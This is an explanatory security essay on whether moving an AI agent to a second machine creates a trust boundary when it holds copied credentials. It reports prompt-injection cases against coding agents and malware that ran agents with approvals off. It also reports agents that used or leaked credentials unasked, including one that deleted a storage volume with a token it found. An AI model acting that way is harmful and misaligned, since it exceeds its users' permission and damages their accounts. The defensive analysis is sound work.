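# What counts as a trust boundary when software agents hold credentials

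## How agents come to hold credentials

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a web service. People use agents to write and test code, answer mail and look after servers. Most of this work happens inside someone's accounts, so the agent needs credentials, which are data such as passwords, tokens or keys that prove to a service that a request is authorised. Because an agent that holds credentials can leak or misuse them, many users run it on a second computer or a rented cloud machine instead of their main laptop. They often then copy their own passwords and keys to that machine. How much protection remains depends on whether the separation between the two machines is a trust boundary, a line between parties trusted to different degrees, where something should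 check each crossing.

### Model, harness and sandbox

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid systems that join ordinary software to AI models, and how the two are joined matters for secrets. A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a server, so an ordinary program, the harness, does both for it. The harness sends the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out that action, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a request. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent asked to update a file calls one tool to read it, generates the new content, and calls another tool to write it.

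The harness runs under a user's account, and by default its tools can do whatever that account can do. For example, a command that the agent runs can read any file the user can read. A sandbox limits this access by running the agent's commands and generated code in a restricted environment, such as a container that exposes one project folder and very little else on the machine. Removing only the agent's shell gives less protection than it appears to because, as NVIDIA warns, tools that only read and write files often open unexpected routes to running code. A sandbox also does not protect a key that the user has put inside it, since anything running there can use the key.

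An agent can use a credential without the model reading it. When an agent uploads code, the harness starts a program called git, which fetches the developer's token from wherever the developer keeps it and sends it to the code host. The model receives only a line reporting success. Credential brokers, separate programs that keep the real credential and add it to requests they approve, rely on this separation. Without a broker, the shell that can start git can usually print the token as well, and the printed text goes to the model. For most users, the model runs on another company's computers. The developer Roleke points out that a coding agent that reads a file uploads it to the model provider. Roleke also observed that agents tend to read files of secrets even when the task has nothing to do with configuration.

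### Why the credentials are usually the user's own

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, starts from the premise that an agent is one more client program to the service it connects to. The service must determine whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, at this time. The question would be easier if the agent had its own account, because it would then be a separate principal (a person, program or machine to which a service gives permissions and attributes actions).

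South writes that, in practice, agents often act indistinguishably from their users. In *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, Markovic (2026) reports the same of agents that staff build inside customer databases and project trackers, and says many of these agents run on employees' credentials. This is probably because the user's credentials already exist and permit the work, whereas a separate account takes time to set up and somebody has to decide what it may do.

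### Kinds of credential and where they sit

| Credential | What it is | Usual storage place |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A phrase that the user types to sign in | Password manager or browser profile; for databases, often a configuration file |
| API key | A long random string that a service issues to a program | Environment variable or configuration file |
| OAuth grant | A user's consent for a program to act in their account, in the form of an access token and often a refresh token | The program's own configuration folder, or the keychain |
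| SSH key | The private half of a key pair, for signing in to servers and code hosts | A file in the user's home folder, sometimes under a passphrase |
| Session cookie | A string that a website gives the browser after sign-in | Browser profile |
| Cloud role | A set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a machine or program | No lasting secret on disk; the machine fetches short-lived keys from the provider |

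Many agents get access to mail and calendars through OAuth. The program that wants access sends the user to a page run by the mail service. The user signs in there, so the program never handles the password, and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues an access token, which commonly lasts about an hour. It often issues a refresh token too, which the program can exchange for new access tokens when the user is away. This makes the refresh token more valuable to anyone who wants lasting access to the mailbox. Long tasks can outlive an access token, as South notes, so an agent that works unattended needs some way to refresh it.

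The storage places differ in how well they protect credentials from a program that runs as the user. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and that the program normally passes on to any program it starts. A key set in the developer's terminal therefore reaches the harness, and then every command the harness runs unless the harness removes it. A `.env` file is a plain text list of such values inside a project folder. Endor Labs, a security company, warns that coding assistants read the whole project for context, including `.env` files, and can copy a live token into new code even when the developer has marked the original file to be left out of publication.

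Keychains and browser profiles offer somewhat more protection. A keychain is the operating system's encrypted store for secrets. It typically unlocks when the user logs in, and programs running as that user can then retrieve secrets from it, sometimes after a prompt. A browser profile is the folder that contains cookies and saved passwords. Browsers generally tie its encryption to the user's login, which helps a lot against someone who steals only the disk but much less against software already running as the user.

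Agents have created new places to store credentials. Many harnesses connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and quickstart guides often tell developers to paste keys into its configuration files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub pages and verified that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. Radware's *The New .env* examined instruction files, in which developers tell an agent how to behave in a project, and found production database passwords and payment-service keys as well as keys for AI models. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through an instruction file, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so the leaks seem to come from a new habit rather than an old one carried over to a new file.

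Sometimes the harness saves the secret to a file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent kept a record in a local settings file to avoid repeating an approval prompt. The record could contain secrets, and developers published the file along with their code. The security firm Apiiro found more than a thousand secrets exposed this way in public repositories.

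### Bearer credentials

Most of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy. The standard term, "bearer token", comes from RFC 6750, which Michael Jones and Dick Hardt wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2012. It defines a bearer token as a security token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Passwords, session cookies, most API keys and most OAuth access tokens fit this description. The client attaches the string to its request, and the service checks it. The design spread because it is so simple that a developer can get a program working with a single line of configuration.

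SSH keys do not fit RFC 6750's definition of a bearer token, because the client never sends the private key to the server. The client signs a message with the key, and the server checks the signature. Amazon's cloud keys also sign requests. But the distinction matters little in practice when someone can read the key file, since a copied private key signs as well as the original. A passphrase on the file helps for as long as the copier lacks it. "Bearer credential" can therefore reasonably mean any credential that works for whoever has a copy, including an unprotected key file.

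Testers at the security firm SRLabs found exposed administrator credentials for a company's AI assistant and signed in with them. The credentials alone were enough because the administration panel required no second factor. The testers could then read every conversation on the platform, open users' uploaded files and change the assistant's configuration.

### Three routes to harm

A stored secret can lead to damage if an outsider copies it or steers the agent that can use it, or if the agent misuses it with no outsider involved.

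In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, attackers copied credentials on a large scale. They stole a token for publishing packages of Nx, a software build tool downloaded roughly four million times a week, and used it to release altered versions. According to the security company Kaspersky, these versions collected secrets from the computers of developers who installed them. They also checked for three coding agents, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and used any they found to search for cryptocurrency wallets, `.env` files and API keys. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, says an agent was useful to the attackers because it was already logged in and could read every file the developer could. The malware started the agent with approval prompts turned off.

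The agents made that search easier, but the attackers were already running their own code on those machines and could have searched without them. In Shai-Hulud 2, another attack through poisoned packages, the attackers collected secrets without manipulating any agent. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 of the infected machines and found 33,185 unique secrets. About 59 per cent of the machines were automated build servers rather than laptops, so keys kept on a separate machine were commonly exposed too.

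Attackers can steer an agent through prompt injection, which means placing their own instructions in material the agent reads. The model receives the user's task and the contents of a web page or document as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text somewhere the agent will later look and never interacts with the agent directly. They consider this the most constrained position for an attacker but also highly realistic, and they cite attacks that reached private code repositories. The attacker may never obtain the secret, because the agent makes the request itself with a genuine credential.

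In April 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, by planting hidden instructions in a GitHub issue, a public note in which users report bugs. Devin followed them. According to *Coding Agent Security*, by kenhuangus, steering the agent this way let the attacker obtain secrets and keys for Amazon's cloud. Newer models resist some of these attacks. In tests described in Okta's *Phishing the agent*, agents built on Anthropic's Claude often noticed suspicious requests, and one refused to supply code that would have exposed the credentials it could see. In another of Okta's tests, an agent posted a screenshot containing a live OAuth token to a Telegram chat. Refusals presumably make leaks rarer, but the agent can still read the token, so the defence has to succeed every time.

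Security agencies take harm seriously even when there is no attacker. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that the US agencies CISA and NIST and the research centre CERT define an insider threat by access rather than intent. An agent with an employee's credentials has that access. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, collected all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. The report also describes an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Reading one setting would presumably have been enough. Configuration files often store harmless settings within a few lines of passwords, so an agent that opens the whole file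 reads both.

Agents also use credentials they find. One user of Google's Antigravity complained, in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, that the agent had read a `.env` file, printed the tokens for several Telegram bots and tried to send messages with them, all without being asked. This is one person's account, and nobody else seems to have examined it. A more serious loss occurred at the software company PocketOS, where, according to Security Magazine, an agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials among other means, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

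### A laptop, a second machine and three keys

Suppose a developer has run an agent for some months on a laptop that also contains a browser signed in to a bank, a password manager, family photographs and the SSH keys for an employer's servers. The developer has grown uneasy about this, so they buy a small second computer (a rented cloud machine would do as well) and move the harness to it.

The agent needs access to do its work, so the developer gives it copies of three credentials. The first is a code-hosting token, which lets the agent read and write the developer's private repositories. The second is an OAuth refresh token for mail, which lets it read the inbox and send replies. The third is a long-lived cloud key from a configuration file, which lets it start and delete servers and storage in the developer's account.

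Copying the three credentials to the new machine takes a few minutes. In this set-up they are all bearer credentials, so they work there without a fresh sign-in. The laptop keeps its copies, so each service now receives requests from two computers and attributes them all to the same developer. Anyone who knows the developer's email address can send the agent something to read.

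## What makes a separation a trust boundary

A second computer separates the agent from the laptop, but whether that separation is also a trust boundary depends partly on the definition. Security engineers use "trust boundary" in several ways, and Microsoft has a stricter term of its own.

### Levels of trust, walls and promises

The broadest definition comes from threat modelling, the practice of examining a design to find how someone could abuse it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas of a system with different levels of trust. Its examples include the line between the public internet and a private network, separate processes (running programs), virtual machines and containers. Engineers draw these boundaries on a diagram because requests that cross them often need authentication and authorisation,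 and the data may need checking or blocking. In *Trust Boundaries in Software Systems*, the computer scientist John Regehr is clearer about whose trust matters, placing a boundary wherever a system's designers or owners trust the code, data or people on one side of an interface more than those on the other.

The developer trusts the agent less than they trust themselves, so by this definition the move created a boundary. But a line on a diagram only marks where a check belongs, and the real system may not have one. Laurens Sion and colleagues set out three meanings of "trust boundary": levels of trust, assumptions about an attacker's abilities, and information about how a system is deployed. Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, added a fourth in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, in which some control separates two principals and the control creates the boundary.

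Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft engineer, gave a stricter definition in 2007 while explaining the limits of a sandbox he had built. Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* describes how his utility PsExec could start a Windows program without the user's administrator rights. The program still ran as that user, so it could read the user's files and open the user's other processes. Malware in the sandbox could insert code into a process outside it, or control one with fake keystrokes and mouse clicks. Windows Vista made both routes harder by giving every process an integrity level and restricting what lower-level processes could do to higher-level ones. Lower-level processes could still read most files, and they could take over a higher-level process by leaving crafted data in shared memory if that process failed to validate the data.

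Russinovich considered this last attack sophisticated, but concluded that because it was possible, integrity levels were not a security boundary. He defined a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass "without the authorization of a security policy". Separate user accounts, each in its own login session, have such a wall between them, and any way past it without permission is a bug.

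A separation that is merely difficult to cross is a poor substitute for a boundary, because its protection depends on how many people are trying to cross it. PsExec's sandbox had some value on older versions of Windows because few people used it and malware authors had not bothered to write an escape. *Malware Isolation and Security Boundaries* (Russinovich, 2007) makes the same point about browser sandboxes from small vendors. For Windows itself, Russinovich wanted a guarantee that malware could not escape by following a recipe. A home-made separation for an agent may likewise hold for years only because nobody has attacked it.

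Microsoft publishes criteria for deciding which reported flaws in Windows it will fix. They define a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. That is close to the threat-modelling definition, but the criteria also name each boundary and attach a commitment to it. A component they do not name as a boundary is, by default, not one. If a reported flaw violates the goal of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance.

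| Status in Microsoft's criteria | Examples | Response to a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Separate user accounts; separate processes; Hyper-V virtual machines; the edge between a device and the network | An update or guidance, if the flaw is severe enough |
| Non-boundary | Windows Server Containers; the line between an administrator and the kernel (the core of the operating system) | No update by default |
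| Defence-in-depth feature | User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes; AppLocker, which blocks unapproved programs | No update by default, though a later version may change it |

In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack objects to this approach, in which a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. He would prefer that a company commit to a trust boundary when it defines one, and publicly abandon it if it proves no good. His example is User Account Control, which Microsoft gave up as a boundary before release because its own security staff had shown that they could not defend it. The feature still had value because it moved programs away from running with administrator rights.

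Shostack is right that a boundary's existence depends on whether a check stops crossings, which a promise to fix flaws does not change. Companies also have a reason to keep their lists of boundaries short, since every entry obliges them to fix more flaws. But most users cannot inspect the Windows kernel, and they can learn from Microsoft's list what the company intends to do when somebody finds a flaw. Without such a commitment, even a widely known flaw may go unfixed.

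It therefore helps to keep both terms. A trust boundary is a line where something should check each crossing. A security boundary is a trust boundary that its maker also commits to defending, so any way through it is a flaw to fix. Nobody else will defend a setup the developer builds at home, so the developer has to. For instance, if the agent's machine can log in to the laptop, the developer should treat that as a flaw, even if it is convenient.

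Shostack has since dropped the word "trust" because some of his students got stuck on what it meant. The new edition of his book, which the Shostack + Friends Blog announces for February 2027, uses only "boundary". In the blog post *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, he explains that people use "boundary" for a conceptual location, for the policy that should apply there and for the technical system that enforces it. The developer has a location in mind (the gap between two computers) and perhaps a policy, but no system at the code host, the mail service or the cloud provider enforces a difference between the two machines. Shostack counts the lack of separate identities for software as a boundary problem.

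### Perimeters, fault boundaries and extra defences

People often take three other kinds of protection for trust boundaries. One is the network perimeter, a guarded edge between an organisation's own network and the internet. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes the traditional approach, in which users who have signed in get broad access once they are on the internal network, so an attacker who gets inside can move from machine to machine with little resistance. It instead starts from the principle that network location alone implies no trust. A perimeter can be a trust boundary for the traffic that passes through it. But the code host is outside the developer's home network and accepts the token from any address, so the token works the same whichever side of a firewall the agent is on.

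A fault boundary keeps a failure in one part of a system from stopping another. A second computer is a good fault boundary because the laptop keeps working if the agent fills the other machine's disk or crashes it. But a fault boundary may not stop an attacker, who can look for a way around it. Windows Server Containers, for example, isolate resources, but Microsoft does not intend them to separate tenants who may attack one another. Separating the machines also doesn't prevent accidents in remote accounts. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume with a token it had found, and could have done so from any computer.

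Defence-in-depth features make an attack harder but aren't guaranteed to stop it. For example, one Windows feature loads programs at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker has to guess where things are. Microsoft reasons that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other technique, such as tricking the user. A model's tendency to refuse suspicious instructions is also a defence-in-depth feature, because nobody can state a policy that it always enforces.

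### Trust domains

Engineers often call what lies on each side of a trust boundary a trust domain. The most exact definition comes from SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs identities that other programs can verify. In SPIFFE, a trust domain is a set of names for programs, backed by an issuing authority. The authority signs each identity with its cryptographic keys, and anyone with the matching public keys can verify it. According to SPIFFE's document on linking domains, each domain acts under its own authority and has its own administration. *WIMSE Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a trust domain more loosely as a logical grouping of systems that share security controls and policies.

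SPIFFE strongly advises against using the same key in several domains. Suppose a company uses the same root key for its production domain and its staging domain, where it tests changes. A production service that checks only whether an identity traces back to that key will also accept programs from staging, unless a later check looks at the domain's name. The domains still have separate names and perhaps separate machines, but the shared key weakens the separation between them.

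Neither definition implies that the members of a domain have no protection from one another. SPIFFE gives programs their own identities, so a service can treat two members of the same domain differently. If a bearer credential is copied from one machine to another, the service can no longer treat the two machines differently. For agents, it is more useful to define a trust domain as a set of principals and machines that rely on the same authority and have no protection from one another.

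NIST's related term, "implicit trust zone", means the area beyond the last checkpoint. NIST compares it to an airport, where passengers go through security and then mix freely with crew and staff at the gates. The checkpoint can't apply any further policy to people who have passed it, so NIST wants the zone to be as small as possible. Unlike a trust domain, which depends on whose authority its members use, a zone depends on where the last check is. Two colleagues' laptops on an office network may therefore be in the same zone but in different domains. The developer's laptop and a rented cloud machine are on different networks, but because they hold the same three credentials, they are in one domain as far as the remote accounts are concerned.

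### How one principal speaks for another

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a theory that makes this precise. They wanted to explain how a computer can work out who is responsible for a request that arrives over a network. In their theory a principal makes statements, and a request is one kind of statement. They write "A says s" when principal A makes statement s. Principal A speaks for principal B, written A ⇒ B, if A's saying something lets us believe that B says the same thing:

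(A ⇒ B) implies ((A says s) implies (B says s))

Formally, A speaks for B (A ⇒ B) when A = A ∧ B, where A ∧ B is a principal that says only what both A and B say. Requiring B's agreement therefore adds nothing, because anything A says counts as said by B too. The relation is transitive, so if A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C.

People cannot make statements directly to a computer. Only a channel can, such as a keyboard's wire, a network connection or a stream of messages under a particular key. The service has to reason back from the channel to a person. For this, Lampson and colleagues use a handoff rule, under which any principal can let another speak for it:

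(A says (B ⇒ A)) implies (B ⇒ A)

We can use the rule to trace a request from the developer's second machine. Let D be the developer, L the laptop, M the second machine, and K the channel of all requests that carry the code-hosting token.

1. The developer signs in and creates the token. In effect, D says (K ⇒ D), so the code host concludes that K ⇒ D.
2. The second machine sends request s with the token. The code host receives "K says s".
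3. Since K ⇒ D, the code host concludes "D says s". It grants the request if the developer may do s.

If the laptop sends the same request, the code host again receives "K says s" and reaches the same conclusion, without using L or M at any step. To attribute the request to the second machine, it would need K ⇒ M, which is false while the laptop can also send on K. Lampson and colleagues state that, in general, a channel using a shared encryption key speaks for the set of principals that know the key. A bearer token is not an encryption key, but it has the same property, since everyone with a copy can send. The code host can therefore infer only that some member of the set {L, M} made the request. If a thief copies the token, the thief joins that set, and nothing changes at the code host.

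A header that names the device proves nothing, because a sender on a channel can always claim to be quoting somebody else. The laptop or a thief can send "M says s" on K as easily as the second machine can. A service can do better with evidence that does not travel with the token, such as a second key that never leaves one machine. It can also check the network address, although Lampson and colleagues warn that this is not a very secure channel.

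They also warn that shared keys suit only groups whose members trust each other completely, at least for messages under that key. Such a group nearly fits the definition of a trust domain. The developer could instead give the second machine its own key and let that key speak for a limited role, "the developer as agent", rather than for the developer outright. The service could then refuse the agent's requests and still accept the laptop's.

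*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest on credentials inherited from people. A separate key is only a partial solution if someone can copy it along with the agent. The paper points out that one agent can run as many identical instances, and that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without binding its identity to hardware.

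### A test in three parts

The useful parts of these definitions combine into a test. A separation is a trust boundary for a particular asset, such as a file or an account, if it meets three conditions:

1. The two sides hold different authority over the asset.
2. Something outside the weaker side's control checks each crossing.
3. Whoever is responsible for the check treats a way round it as a defect.

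It matters that the test names an asset, because the same separation can protect the family photographs and leave the cloud account open.

Asking what the check depends on helps determine what is outside the weaker side's control. Engineers call the parts it depends on the trusted computing base. Lampson and colleagues describe this as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. If a part outside this base fails, the system may refuse a request it should have granted, but it must not grant one it should have refused.

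The separation between two accounts on one computer depends on a trusted computing base that includes the kernel and anyone with administrator rights. Microsoft counts administrators as part of it because they can switch off security features and remove updates. An agent that can run commands as an administrator is therefore inside the trusted computing base, and a check that depends on the kernel cannot contain it. Copying a cloud key similarly makes the cloud account's security depend on every machine with a copy and the software running there, including the harness on the second computer and every package the agent installs on it.

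| Separation | Different authority? | Check outside the agent's control? | Bypass a defect? | Trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore file | No | No, if the agent has a shell | Usually not | No |
| Second process, same user | No | No | No | No |
| Second user account | Yes, for local files | Yes, the kernel | Yes | Yes, for local files |
| Container | Depends on what it exposes | Yes, a kernel it shares with the host | Depends on the product | Sometimes |
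| Virtual machine | Yes, unless it shares folders | Yes, the hypervisor | Yes, for Hyper-V | Yes, for files outside it |
| Second computer with copied keys | For the laptop's files only | For the laptop's files only | For the laptop's files only | For the laptop's files only |

An ignore file lists files that the agent's tools should skip. It can prevent accidents, but the user's account can still read the files, so a command that the agent runs can print them. The software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) wants enforced exclusions, and complains in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that there is no good way to allow access to everything except a password manager, a bank, one credentials file and the keys in environment variables.

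A helper program that holds the cloud key gains little protection from running as a separate process if the agent runs under the same account. Microsoft lists the process boundary among those it defends, but the goal is to stop an unauthorised process from accessing another, and Windows by default gives an account full access to its own processes.

A separate user account passes the test for local files if it has no administrator rights. The kernel blocks the agent from opening the developer's folders, and Microsoft commits to fixing ways around that block. But Alpert observes that in practice everyone does all their work under a single account. And if the developer copies the three credentials into the new account's folder, the agent can still use the repositories, the mail and the cloud account.

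Containers are the hardest case. Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance lists them as trust boundaries, but its servicing criteria list Windows Server Containers as a non-boundary. The two are compatible if the guidance marks places that need a check and the criteria describe which checks Microsoft will defend. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. For hostile tenants, Microsoft recommends Hyper-V isolated containers, which it defends as it defends virtual machines. Protection depends as much on what the user exposes to the container as on the product, so a container that can read the whole home folder does not protect the keys in it.

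A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a separate program, the hypervisor, controls its access to the hardware. Microsoft's stated goal for this boundary is to prevent an unauthorised Hyper-V guest from reading or changing another guest's code and data. The stated goal covers only guests, but an escape to the host would presumably expose the other guests too. The boundary does not protect anything the user deliberately shares with the virtual machine, such as a folder or a key.

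The second computer with copied keys has a trust boundary between it and the files on the laptop, as long as the agent has no login there, because Windows treats the network edge of a device as a security boundary. For the repositories, mailbox and cloud account, the separation fails the first condition because both machines use the developer's credentials. An attacker who controls the agent can use these services without bypassing anything or exploiting a defect, since each service is working as intended.

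### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw is agent software that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat services. Its central program, the gateway, authenticates callers, routes their messages and applies the rules on which tools the agent may use. Other devices can pair with a gateway as nodes and run commands for it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets one trust boundary per gateway and recommends a separate operating-system user, computer or rented server for each.

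This boundary mainly separates groups of people. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority, so users who may be hostile to one another need separate gateways. Within a gateway, an unsandboxed agent can by default read and search every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw does not count this as a vulnerability, because it expects people who share a gateway to trust each other. An operator can restrict this access or give teammates different roles, but OpenClaw describes the roles as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation between tenants.

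In OpenClaw, the gateway and its nodes form one operator trust domain. Pairing a node can involve a strict check without creating a boundary between the two machines. By default, the gateway connects to the new device over SSH, reads its identity, and approves the pairing only if the device's key exactly matches the one in the request, so the key must already be under the operator's account on a machine the operator controls. This is good evidence that the node belongs to the operator, which is why OpenClaw places it inside the operator's domain. If the developer ran the gateway on the laptop and paired the second computer as a node, the two machines would form one trust domain.

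OpenClaw can also ask for approval before the agent runs a command. Like an ignore file, these approvals cover the expected route but miss some others. According to OpenClaw, each approval is tied to the exact request and makes a best effort to cover the local files the request names, but approvals do not account for every way an interpreter can load code. The documentation calls them guardrails and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where users need a strong boundary. The prompts are off by default for a single trusted operator.

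OpenClaw's most contentious choice is to close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This fits the three-part test, because the injected text gets the agent to use authority it already has, and the attacker bypasses no check. But the victim loses just as much as if the attacker had bypassed one, and an operator who reports the problem should not expect a fix. OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. It says most failures happen because somebody messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked.

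OpenClaw does enforce some boundaries between the model and the operator. An OpenClaw advisory from May (GitHub, 2026) describes a gap in the guard that stops an agent from changing the gateway's saved configuration. The maintainers rated the gap high severity because, in their security model, the agent is not a trusted principal and the guard is an explicit boundary between model and operator. After the fix, an agent can change only a narrow set of settings through the gateway, including some prompt and model settings. The guard rejects other changes before they reach the gateway's update function.

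This guard passes the test for changes that go through the gateway, because the agent has less authority than the operator, the guard runs outside the model, and the maintainers treated the gap as a defect. But the configuration is also a file on the gateway's computer, and OpenClaw says to treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator. An agent whose shell runs unsandboxed under the gateway's own account can presumably edit it directly. The guard then protects the configuration only if a sandbox or a separate account also prevents direct edits.

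The developer's mail grant lets more people influence the agent. OpenClaw's rule about shared authority concerns people who can message the agent, but email senders also share the agent's authority to the extent that the model follows instructions in their emails. Running a separate gateway on the second computer would keep the agent's sessions and configuration apart from the laptop's, but with the same token, mail grant and cloud key, the agent would still act as the developer at all three services.

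## What a separate device or cloud instance changes

The second computer protects the laptop's files but not the three remote accounts. A machine's reach is everything that a party controlling it can read or change, both on the machine and in remote services. Listing each machine's reach helps to compare this arrangement with others.

### A formula for reach

The reach of a machine M is

R(M) = D(M) ∪ P(k₁) ∪ … ∪ P(kₙ)

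where D(M) is the data on M, k₁ to kₙ are the keys present on it, and P(k) is everything that key k permits. "Key" here covers any credential, including a session cookie or an OAuth grant. The symbol ∪ combines the sets and counts any overlap once. The controlling party might be the agent, malware, or an outsider who steers the agent through prompt injection.

Suppose the developer copies every key from the laptop L to the second machine M. The local part, D(M), contains little more than an operating system and the agent's working files, so it is much smaller than D(L), which includes the photographs and documents. But the remote part, P(k₁) ∪ … ∪ P(kₙ), is the same for both machines.

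In the running example the developer copied only three keys, so

R(M) = D(M) ∪ P(token) ∪ P(mail grant) ∪ P(cloud key)

The bank session, the password manager and the SSH keys for the employer's servers stay on the laptop, so an attacker who takes over the second machine does not get them.

The developer can easily undercount the keys, because one key can lead to another. For example, if a private repository contains a database password in a `.env` file, the code-hosting token also opens the database. The mail grant is worse, because many websites reset forgotten passwords by emailing a link. Anyone who can read the inbox can take over accounts on those sites, unless the site also asks for a second factor. So the developer should list the keys on the machine, add every key that those can fetch, and repeat until there are no new ones. The final list may include some accounts that seemed to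 stay behind on the laptop.

The formula describes the worst case but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also leaves out services that require no key, such as a home file server that accepts connections from any computer on the same network.

### Four arrangements

The table applies the formula to the running example. In the last two rows, the developer changes the agent's credentials as well as its machine.

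| Arrangement | Data on the agent's machine | Who can read or use the secrets | Services exposed through that machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Everything the developer keeps there | The agent and any other program running as the developer | Repositories, mailbox, cloud account, bank session, employer's servers, and the password manager's accounts while it is unlocked |
| Second machine with copied keys | The agent's working files | Programs running as the developer on the laptop, or under the agent's account on the second machine | Repositories, mailbox and cloud account |
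| Second machine with its own accounts | The agent's working files | Programs on the second machine, for the agent's own keys only | One shared repository, the agent's mailbox and the agent's cloud account |
| Cloud instance with an attached role | The agent's working files | Any program on the instance, people who administer the cloud account and, in principle, the provider | Whatever the role permits, plus whatever any copied keys permit |

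In the third arrangement, the developer opens a second account at the code host and invites it to one repository. The agent gets its own mailbox, to which the developer forwards messages that need work, and a cloud account that contains nothing else. The code host can now deny the agent access to a repository that the developer can open, so the separation can pass the three-part test for remote services too. An attacker who controls the agent still gets the shared repository and the forwarded messages.

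Separate accounts also limit what the agent can do. It can't reply from the developer's address, and the developer has to share work with it piece by piece. That may be fine for code, but an assistant that sorts the developer's inbox needs access to that inbox. Many people will therefore mix the two, for example by giving the agent separate accounts for code and cloud but access to their own mailbox. They can read the table one service at a time, with the mailbox in the second row and everything else in the third.

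### What a second copy costs

A key copied to a second machine can leak from either one. Suppose, for illustration, that each place holding the key has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that neither machine leaks it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance of a leak is 9.75%, almost double the figure for one copy. With n places and a chance p for each, the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a third copy in a backup raises it to about 14.3%.

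Real leaks are not fully independent. If the developer installs the same poisoned package on both machines, both copies leak, and if the two machines always leaked together, the second copy would add no risk. The calculation also ignores that the risk from running the agent moves with it to the new machine. A fairer comparison splits the risk into three parts, again with invented numbers: 4% from running the agent, 1% from everything else the developer does on the laptop, and 2% from the new machine's own weaknesses, such as a missed update or an exposed login page.

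| Arrangement | Chance that the photographs leak | Chance that the developer's three keys leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the laptop | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Second machine, keys copied | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Second machine, keys moved and deleted from the laptop | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Second machine, agent has its own accounts | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the second row, for example, the keys stay secret only if none of the three risks occurs, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 6.9%. If the three risks are independent and above zero, moving the agent makes the photographs safer, but copying the keys makes the keys more likely to leak. If the agent has its own accounts, it holds different keys, which have a 5.9% chance of leaking but permit much less.

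### How the same keys reach a separate machine

Besides the three keys the developer copied on purpose, others can end up on the new machine without anyone deciding to copy them, often because the developer signs in with an account they already use.

A Mac mini is a popular choice for running agents, and its owner will probably sign in to iCloud while setting it up. If the owner uses iCloud Keychain, the new Mac can then join what Apple's *Secure keychain syncing* calls a circle of trust, either with the approval of a device already in the circle or through a recovery process. Apple designed the process so that all devices in the circle end up with the same synced items, including Safari usernames, passwords and credit card numbers, as well as Wi-Fi passwords. The encryption keeps these items from Apple and from devices outside the circle, but the agent's Mac receives them because it is now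 in the circle.

Items that third-party apps add to the keychain stay on the device by default, so a harness's tokens may not sync. But a saved password for the code host can give an attacker more access than a token, which may cover only part of what the account can do. The attacker would still need the second factor if the account has one.

According to Google's *Get your bookmarks, passwords, and more on all your devices*, a user who signs in to Chrome can likewise find saved passwords, payment details and extensions on every device where they are signed in. Google also notes that people can sign in to Chrome through a service such as Gmail, and that signing in to Chrome signs them in to Google's other web services. To approve the mail grant, the developer has to sign in to the mail service in a browser. If they use Chrome on the agent's machine and accept the offer to sign in to the browser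 too, the machine may get all the developer's saved passwords along with the mail grant.

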